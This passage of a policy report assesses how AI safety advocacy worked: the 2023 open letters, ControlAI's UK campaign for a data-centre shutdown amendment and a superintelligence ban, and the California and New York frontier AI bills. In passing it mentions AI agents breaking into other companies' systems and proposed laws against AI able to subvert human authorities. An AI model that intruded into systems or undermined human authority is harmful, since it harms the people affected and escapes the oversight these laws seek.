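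On restrictions, the open-weights coalition was also defending existing policy, which is usually easier than changing it, so the continued availability of open models would be weak evidence that its letter worked.

### Did the 2023 letters change government policy?

The strongest claims for any of these letters concern the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute wrote that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since: congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Aguirre's anniversary article added President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the AI safety summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park. Neither text offers evidence that the letter caused these events.

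The rival explanation for government action in 2023 is the release of ChatGPT. Millions of people, including politicians and their children, tried the chatbot in the months after its release and saw what AI could do. On this view, governments would have acted without the letters, which were themselves a response to ChatGPT. The order of events rules out some claims about the letters' influence but leaves others open.

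| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter |
| 4 May 2023 | The heads of four AI companies meet officials at the White House |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 24 May 2023 | The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
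| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces an AI safety summit |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit |

The EU had proposed its AI law nearly two years before the pause letter appeared, so the letter could at most have affected the provisions on general-purpose models, which were added later. The extinction statement came too late to explain the White House meeting or the best-known Senate hearing. The pause letter came early enough to have influenced both, and one of the three witnesses at the hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed it. But even without the letter, senators had an obvious reason to question the head of the company behind ChatGPT. Six months after the letter, Marcus complained of "lots of photo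 opportunities" and no new laws.

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that open letters about AI had an effect. Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement the day after its release, saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and he announced the summit a week later. The summit also dealt specifically with frontier AI, the letters' subject. However, Sunak had met the three company heads six days before they signed the statement, and his office's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats, so he had heard of the danger before the statement came out. The statement may still have made it easier for him to justify a summit on such an unusual subject.

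The executive order is a weaker case. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and called for guidance on watermarking. Both measures resemble items on the pause letter's list, but such ideas were common in policy circles, and seven companies had already promised outside testing and watermarking in July. The match could easily have been coincidental, so in process tracing it counts as weak evidence that the letter influenced the order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

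Public concern about AI did grow. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* gave the pause letter some credit for making people more willing to voice deep fears about AI. Pew's figures can't confirm that, because ChatGPT and the news coverage of it could also have raised concern in the eight months between the surveys. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll predated the extinction statement.

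The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. ChatGPT is probably why governments took up AI in 2023 at all, but on its own it would more likely have prompted hearings about cheating, copyright, jobs and false information than concern about human extinction. The letters helped direct attention to catastrophic risk, as did the company heads and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google that May to speak about the danger. The hearings would very probably have taken place without the letters. It is less certain that a summit devoted to frontier AI would have, though private meetings may have done more than the letters to bring it about.

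### What might make a letter more effective

A signature is informative if the person would not have signed without holding the view, which is more likely when signing carries a risk. A member of the public risks nothing by adding a name to a web page, so a minister who hears of 100,000 signatures learns mainly that the organisers can reach many people. An engineer who signs a letter saying Washington should be able to slow down the engineer's own employer might be risking a career.

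Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have risked less than one might expect, since two of the employers endorsed it. In a count made on the first evening, quoted by thezvi and based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The share was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. Perhaps his approval made signing safe, or perhaps Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. If approval was the reason, an official can learn more from each of the 199 Google signatures than from each of the 546 Anthropic ones.

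A specific request gives officials something to act on, but it may also put off potential signatories. The pause letter made the most specific request of the four safety letters, and that request was not met. Even so, its wording was unclear enough that its organisers later had to explain that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean a threshold of computing power. The extinction statement attracted the chief executives by asking for nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* is in between, because the government could meet its request with anything from a modest research grant to an arms-control treaty. Somebody will therefore be able to claim success after almost any official action. There are too few letters, and they differ in too many other ways, to tell whether specific ones change more policy.

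Paid follow-up seems the most promising of the three, because press coverage of a letter lasts for days, while passing a law takes months or years. The Future of Life Institute published a paper of policy recommendations three weeks after the pause letter. Its *FLI Open Letters* also lists an October 2023 joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, which asked for three concrete US policies. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies behind the open-weights letter have permanent lobbying staffs.

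But follow-up does not guarantee much progress. The institute's letter against autonomous weapons, which its website dates to February 2016, has 34,378 signatures, more than the pause letter. The institute has kept working on the issue since, and in September 2026 it celebrated a call by government leaders to begin treaty negotiations.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about the pause letter was that nobody could enforce it. The institute replied that companies might privately welcome a pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. It also hoped the proposal would direct political will towards the slower measures on its list. The institute described the companies' problem correctly, but a letter does not solve it, because no company could check that the others had stopped. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*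 three years later effectively conceded this by asking first for the tools to check.

Other critics distrusted the signatories. Musk was setting up his own AI company when he called for a pause. The executives who signed the extinction statement were describing their own products as powerful enough to threaten humanity, which critics saw as advertising or as an invitation to write rules that would shut out smaller rivals. These motives don't explain why the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed, since neither was selling a frontier model. Self-interest doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the signatories who had least to gain. The same applies to the open-weights letter, because Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted it in his first post on X, sells the chips that open models run on.

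Reid Hoffman accused the pause letter's organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. As a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, Hoffman also had a stake in the matter. If the letter offended developers, many of them did not stay offended for long. Hoffman's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, for example, signed the extinction statement two months later.

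A more serious objection is that talk of future catastrophe distracts governments from the harm AI is already doing. The first work cited in the pause letter was a paper on the dangers of large language models, and its authors responded with a statement accusing the institute of ignoring exploited workers and biased systems in favour of imaginary digital minds. The institute answered that it worried about both and had supported rules on present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said much the same. Some evidence supports their replies. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were more worried about present harms, and Biden's executive order had sections on discrimination, privacy and workers as well as on dangerous models. The Bletchley summit better supports the critics, because the British government deliberately limited it to frontier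 AI.

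## What do sustained campaigns aimed at legislators achieve?

Unlike most people who sign open letters, legislators can vote on laws, and a sustained campaign approaches them repeatedly, usually one at a time. The best-documented example in AI policy is the British campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff began contacting UK politicians in December 2024, and 125 of them had signed its statement by 5 May 2026.

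Most of the published figures on the campaign come from an assessment that lgonza co-wrote, which recommends giving ControlAI more money. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and was able to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism. They also give enough detail for readers to redo the calculations, and some of the results are less favourable than the authors suggest.

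### From a cold email to an amendment

ControlAI's method has five steps: cold contact, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action.

According to lgonza, ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, so its staff wrote to politicians who had never heard of them. About three of its nine to 15 employees worked on this. ControlAI also gave the public an easy way to write to their representatives. Its mailing list has over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these emails with five to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This estimate covers only direct effects, and some emails may also have helped ControlAI get meetings.

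The staff held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, which is a high rate for strangers raising an unusual subject. But 48.5% of 160 is only about 78, so about 45 of the 125 signatures probably came another way. lgonza mentions politicians who signed by email or before their meeting started. Some of them may have already agreed with ControlAI, in which case the campaign found them but did not persuade them. Finding supporters is still useful, and on the "legislative subsidy" account of lobbying, most of the work should start there.

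ControlAI's campaign statement opens by referring to an open letter, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads called extinction risk from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

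lgonza rates this as a demanding thing to sign. It is less demanding than it looks. Signatories do not predict extinction themselves, only note that experts have warned of it, and they do not call for a ban. Labour signatories are asking a Labour government to keep its word.

The 125 signatures amount to about 42 for each of the three staff over 16 months, or 31 a year. Dividing by all nine to 15 employees gives eight to 14 each over the same 16 months. The true figure is somewhere in between, because the first calculation leaves out the people who ran the mailing list and the media work, and the second includes people working on other countries.

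Fewer politicians did more than sign. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence, two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, and one amendment to a government bill. In one debate, Westminster Brief reports, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. The Lords discuss several subjects on most sitting days, and debates like these do not bind ministers.

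| Step | Result by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Briefing | More than 160 meetings |
| Signature | 125 politicians |
| Public statement | 20 statements |
| Parliamentary action | Two Lords debates and one amendment with 11 co-sponsors |
| Policy change | None |

The published count has hardly moved since. Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" lawmakers on 30 July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the same figure. The campaign may have run out of easy recruits, or ControlAI may have turned to its next request. In September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in the UK. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. A ban is a much bigger request than regulation, yet 70 is not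 far short of the 93 members of the two Westminster chambers who had signed the earlier statement by May. If most of the letter's signatories had also signed that statement, they were not just being polite when they signed it.

### What happened to the amendment and the ban

The amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), is the campaign's most concrete result. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's input and tabled it with a cross-party group in March 2026 as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill was a sensible choice because it had the government's support and a place in the timetable, so a clause added to it would be very likely to become law.

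Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. It would have allowed new regulations giving the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, power to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- somebody or something had compromised an important computer network;
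- an AI system had caused or contributed to this;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services.

Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of any shutdown order, and operators could have gone to the High Court. The clause also required the government to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* pointed out that the clause's definition of superintelligence could be the first in law.

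MPs debated it on 16 June. Sobel argued that a minister needed a last resort if AI attacked critical infrastructure, and other Labour MPs supported him. But he told the House he would not push the clause to a vote, and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill (Hansard, 2026). The Commons passed the bill that day without it.

Sobel would almost certainly have lost a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that did go to a vote, which the government defeated by 178, 107 and 84 votes. Avoiding a heavy defeat kept relations with ministers friendly, but without a vote, nobody knows how many of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement would have voted against their party for a measure to implement it.

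The clause then moved to the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, had tabled a revised version by 14 August. The revised clause extends the duties from data centres to AI providers and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison. A Grand Committee does not vote, so a single objection can stop an amendment there. Peers can vote at a later stage, and governments lose such votes fairly often, but the Commons can reverse the result.

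Sobel introduced a bill for the ban itself, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill would outlaw AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would also restrict precursors to such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

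Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher little more than a short speech in favour of a new law. It is a private member's bill, so it has no claim on government time, and such bills rarely become law. Its second reading was set for 13 November, but the government had already called the bill the wrong approach. An earlier private member's bill to regulate AI did not progress beyond its formal introduction. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, in March 2025. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that Lord Holmes of Richmond was still asking ministers about the case for a cross-sector AI law in June 2026.

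### How good are 125 signatures?

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited politicians about as fast as any of them, at 94 a year, with fewer staff and fewer advantages. The eight campaigns are all well known and fairly successful, so the standard is high. The difficulty is that a signature meant something different in nearly every case.

| Campaign | Signatures | What signing involved | Staff on parliamentary work |
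|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 politicians, about 47 of them MPs | Publicly supporting binding AI regulation | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | Backing a particular climate and nature bill | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | Backing a referendum on EU membership | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | Accepting broad principles | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | Signing letters to a newspaper | 0.5–2, informally |
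| Results UK | Over 375 politicians | Joining a parliamentary group on an issue | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | Filling in an online pledge | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | Promising to vote with the climate in mind | Unknown |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | Signing a parliamentary motion | 10–20 |

Two of the eight campaigns recruited voters or councillors, which is little evidence of how hard it is to recruit members of a national parliament, so this comparison leaves them out. Some of the others asked politicians only to join a group or accept broad principles, which commits them to very little. ControlAI asked for more than that. Zero Hour asked for more than ControlAI did, because its supporters had to back the text of a bill.

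ControlAI's figure of 94 legislators a year also overstates its relative success, because it includes peers, who never face the voters, and members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on a Westminster bill. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, with 192 in about five and a half years, and the People's Pledge signed up 87 in a single year.

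lgonza also concludes that briefings produce more endorsements per staff member than grassroots campaigning does. Zero Hour recruited about 45 MPs and peers a year with one or two staff, so each of them accounted for somewhere between 22 and 45, compared with 31 at ControlAI. With estimates as rough as these, the two methods can't be ranked. Another figure, that ControlAI had reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians, seems to count devolved politicians among the signatories but not among the people who could have signed. For Westminster alone, the share is between 6% and 7%.

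ControlAI deserves credit for working on a much newer subject than Zero Hour, which began after Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI began. In 2024 it was far from obvious that politicians from several parties would sign a text that mentions extinction. Still, lgonza goes too far in saying that ControlAI had no structural advantages. The 2023 extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and Labour's promise of binding rules had all made its work easier.

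### The campaign that ended in a law

The biggest policy change in the comparison came after a campaign whose signatures were among the easiest to give. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to demand a law with binding targets for cutting carbon emissions. 412 MPs supported it by signing an early day motion, which is formally a request for a debate but in practice a list of names. Eighteen months after the launch, the government promised a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, its annual programme of legislation. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

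lgonza places this 18-month milestone beside ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months, as if the two campaigns had been keeping pace. But one is a government's commitment to legislate, and the other is a signature count. When ControlAI's own campaign was 18 months old, Sobel was telling the Commons that he would not ask for a vote.

The Big Ask differed from ControlAI's campaign mainly in scale. It was signed by 412 MPs, or 64% of the total, compared with about 7% for ControlAI, so ministers could be confident that a bill would pass. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, roughly 300 per constituency, while ControlAI's campaign produced 10,000 emails, or about 15 per constituency. Friends of the Earth also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and several times as many people working on Parliament as ControlAI.

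However, the campaign may not deserve all the credit. The public already accepted that climate change was a problem. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to show that his party had become greener and called for a climate bill himself, so Labour had little to gain by resisting. A government review of the costs of climate change, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, appeared a few weeks before the Queen's Speech. Without the Big Ask, Britain might still have passed a climate law, though perhaps later or with weaker targets.

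### Experiments on contacting legislators

ControlAI's figures have no control group. Politicians who agree to meet after a cold email about superintelligence are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore it, and nobody knows how many would have signed if ControlAI had sent them the statement without a meeting. In field experiments, researchers solve this problem by choosing at random which legislators to contact.

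In a New Hampshire experiment, groups campaigning for a smoke-free workplace bill asked their supporters to email some state legislators and not others. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) found that the emails raised the chance of a favourable vote by roughly 20 percentage points. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned Michigan state legislators to receive either phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill or no calls. The calls increased support for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

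For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, without asking them for anything. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. This suggests that politicians often don't know what their constituents think and will adjust when they find out. An advocacy group that tries this risks finding that voters disagree with it.

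Professional lobbying has done worse. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Michael Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no detectable effect on legislators' support. These null results don't prove that lobbying never works, because a few contacts on a few bills may be too weak a test, and an experiment on votes can't detect lobbying that works by helping existing allies. But they are a reason to doubt that ControlAI's briefings changed the minds of nearly half the people briefed.

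The positive results may not carry over to Britain either. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents only a few thousand people and has almost no staff, so a handful of emails stands out. A British MP represents more than 70,000 voters, receives many emails from organised campaigns, and usually votes as the party instructs. The experiments also involved fairly small bills on which many legislators may not have had firm views.

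Even a large effect might not have been enough to change the votes' results on the cyber security bill. The government won the closest of the three votes by 246 to 162. If calls had reached all 246 MPs on the winning side and moved 12% of them, about 30 would have switched, and the amendment would still have lost by 24. Calls work best when a vote is already close, and they can't do anything if there is no vote.

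ControlAI could test its method with little extra effort. Three people cannot brief every member of both Houses at once, so some politicians have to wait. If ControlAI chose the order at random, it could compare the politicians it had already approached with those still waiting, counting speeches and votes as well as signatures.

### What protest groups have obtained

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises demonstrations for an international halt to training the most powerful models. Its best-known success with legislators is a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing detailed safety information. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had signed the letter. PauseAI's supporters had protested outside Google DeepMind's London office two months earlier.

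The signatories included Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, who both also appear in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Because the two groups' lists overlap, adding their totals would overstate the number of interested politicians. The letter asked Google to keep a promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no law followed.

### Why signatures stop short of law

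ControlAI can get meetings, signatures and debates, and can even get a draft clause in front of the House of Commons. The process fails at the next step, when a minister has to adopt the proposal. Most of the politicians it has recruited are backbenchers or peers, who cannot adopt it themselves.

AI companies concentrate on ministers, who can set policy. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one across 350 meetings. Google and its DeepMind division had 37 meetings there, more than all non-industry groups combined.

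These figures measure access, and ministers had ordinary reasons to see AI companies, such as investment, data centres and software for public services. As lgonza concedes, it is also unfair to compare industry's meetings with ministers to ControlAI's briefings of backbenchers. But the comparison shows how little of ControlAI's effort has reached the people who control the timetable, apart from its briefing for the prime minister's office and a full draft bill it presented there.

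Ministers' language has changed less than the number of signatures. In November 2025, a minister said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Early in 2026, the government told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" (Westminster Brief, 2026). In September it rejected the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). This is the closest the government has come to changing its position so far, but it followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which would have given ministers reason to explore such measures without any campaign.

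Political circumstances may yet help ControlAI. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel notes that AI policy is now represented in Cabinet under the new government and that Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. If ministers decide they want a shutdown power, ControlAI and its allies have a proposal ready and several politicians who can explain it.

The method may also work better where individual legislators have more power, as committee chairs do in the US Congress. One ControlAI employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and lgonza says this led the Canadian parliament to hold several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 staff briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period.

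## How did campaigns for state AI safety bills succeed or fail?

ControlAI's proposals stalled because no minister adopted them. Advocates in California and New York got further through state legislatures, where an ordinary member's bill can reach the governor. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it.

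All three bills dealt with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack by itself. They mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, outside groups can sponsor a legislator's bill, which usually means helping to draft it and leading the campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

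California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a covered model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill.

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to one in May. Opposition grew over the summer, when OpenAI's leaders came out against the bill and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the risks it addressed were "hypothetical". The California Chamber of Commerce thought it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

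On 15 August, Wiener responded to advice from industry by dropping a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges, according to Bustamante. A nine-member board inside an existing agency would have overseen the rules instead. Anthropic, which had asked for several changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the industry still opposed it. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9.

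Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than it had received, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than 40 years.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of large models. He also wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same day, he enlisted AI experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

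### SB 53 and the September cuts

Wiener started again in 2025 with a much smaller bill, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Newsom's experts published their report in June, and on 9 July Wiener added its main recommendations to the bill. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the largest developers would now have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements, for which the bill later became famous, were not in the version the Senate passed in May.

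Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, and the Secure AI Project joined them. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists nearly 50 supporters, including the state Democratic Party, trade unions and the University of California. Anthropic also supported the bill. The eight listed opponents were mostly business groups, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

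Late in the session, legislators cut the bill back. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which included:

- removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
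- taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replacing the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers with yearly advice to the legislature from another department;
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- barring local governments from regulating frontier models themselves.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. The committee itself said legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is nearly conclusive evidence that opponents changed the text, though it doesn't show which company or trade group won which change.

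The last amendments to SB 53 are dated 5 September. The committee considered them on 11 September, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day. The Senate then approved the final text by 29 votes to eight (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. The legislature had been about as willing to pass that stricter bill in 2024, so the governor's decision explains the bills' different outcomes.

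Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as protecting the public while supporting innovation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he also called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of comprehensive federal rules.

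Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it could miss dangerous models from small developers, cannot explain why he signed SB 53, because it applies to both bills. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His demand for evidence is a better explanation, since SB 53 drew on a report he had commissioned. SB 53 also required much less of companies, and Anthropic's support made it harder to argue that no frontier developer could accept it. Any of these factors could have mattered more than the objection he emphasised in 2024.

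### The RAISE Act and Hochul's rewrite

In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores led the campaign from inside the legislature. The bill they introduced in early 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, protected employees who raised concerns and provided for audit reports. The version the legislature passed in June contained neither provision.

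The version that passed was still stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Senator Gounardes compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

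A California governor must accept or reject a bill as the legislature passed it. New York governors can bargain after the vote, agreeing to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. Hochul did this in December 2025. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Gounardes and Bores celebrated a victory "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), but the amendments would soon remove most of the text they had passed.

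Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. It copies much of SB 53, drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. But it is stronger than California's law in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charge developers for its running costs.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists the audits and the employee protections among the provisions that the amendments removed. But the text that passed in June contained neither, so the legislature had dropped them before Hochul had to decide.

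California's SB 53 probably both helped the RAISE Act become law and weakened it. The largest developers already had to follow California's rules, which made it easier for Hochul to sign something similar. But SB 53 also gave opponents a weaker law to recommend as a model.

### What each text required

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly as the legislature passed it, so it needs one column. The RAISE Act needs two.

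| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, as passed and signed | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Testing | Tests before release; outside audits | Publish and follow a risk plan; publish summaries of risk assessments; no audits | Written safety plan; keep detailed test records; no audits | Much the same as SB 53 |
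| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks | None in the bill | None in the law |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability to the state beyond penalties | Damages and court orders | None for breaking the safety rules | Court orders | None |

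Both final laws also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the law.

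### Was SB 1047 a failure?

SB 1047 was vetoed and so changed no policy, and several supporters think the veto did lasting damage. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local in September 2026 that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said California could already have been setting up mandatory audits. SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, which were most of what had made SB 1047 demanding.

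The other reading is that SB 1047 made it possible for SB 53 to pass. The documentary evidence for this is stronger than for any effect of the 2023 open letters. Newsom announced his group of experts the day he vetoed SB 1047, and he probably would not have convened them then without a bill to reject. Wiener expanded SB 53 three weeks after the group published its final report, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

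Wiener and two of the groups that sponsored SB 1047 also worked on SB 53, and they had experience of what industry would fight. Anthropic said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 before supporting SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the experts' report had perhaps given Wiener "the green light" to try again.

But we can't know from the documents what would have happened if Wiener had introduced something like SB 53 in 2024. Newsom might have signed it, giving California its law a year earlier. Or the companies might have fought the smaller bill just as hard, since nobody would yet have seen a larger one to compare it with. By 2025 they had also spent another year publishing safety plans voluntarily, which made a law requiring such plans easier for them to accept.

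SB 53 probably would not have passed when it did, or in the form it did, without SB 1047. SB 1047's failure was still a defeat for people who wanted audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and SB 53 included neither.

### What a bill gives a campaign

Unlike an open letter, a bill has deadlines. Legislators have to pass it before the session ends, and the governor then has a limited time to act. Opponents also have to respond in that time. In 2024 OpenAI could not wait for public interest in AI safety to fade, because SB 1047 might have become law within weeks.

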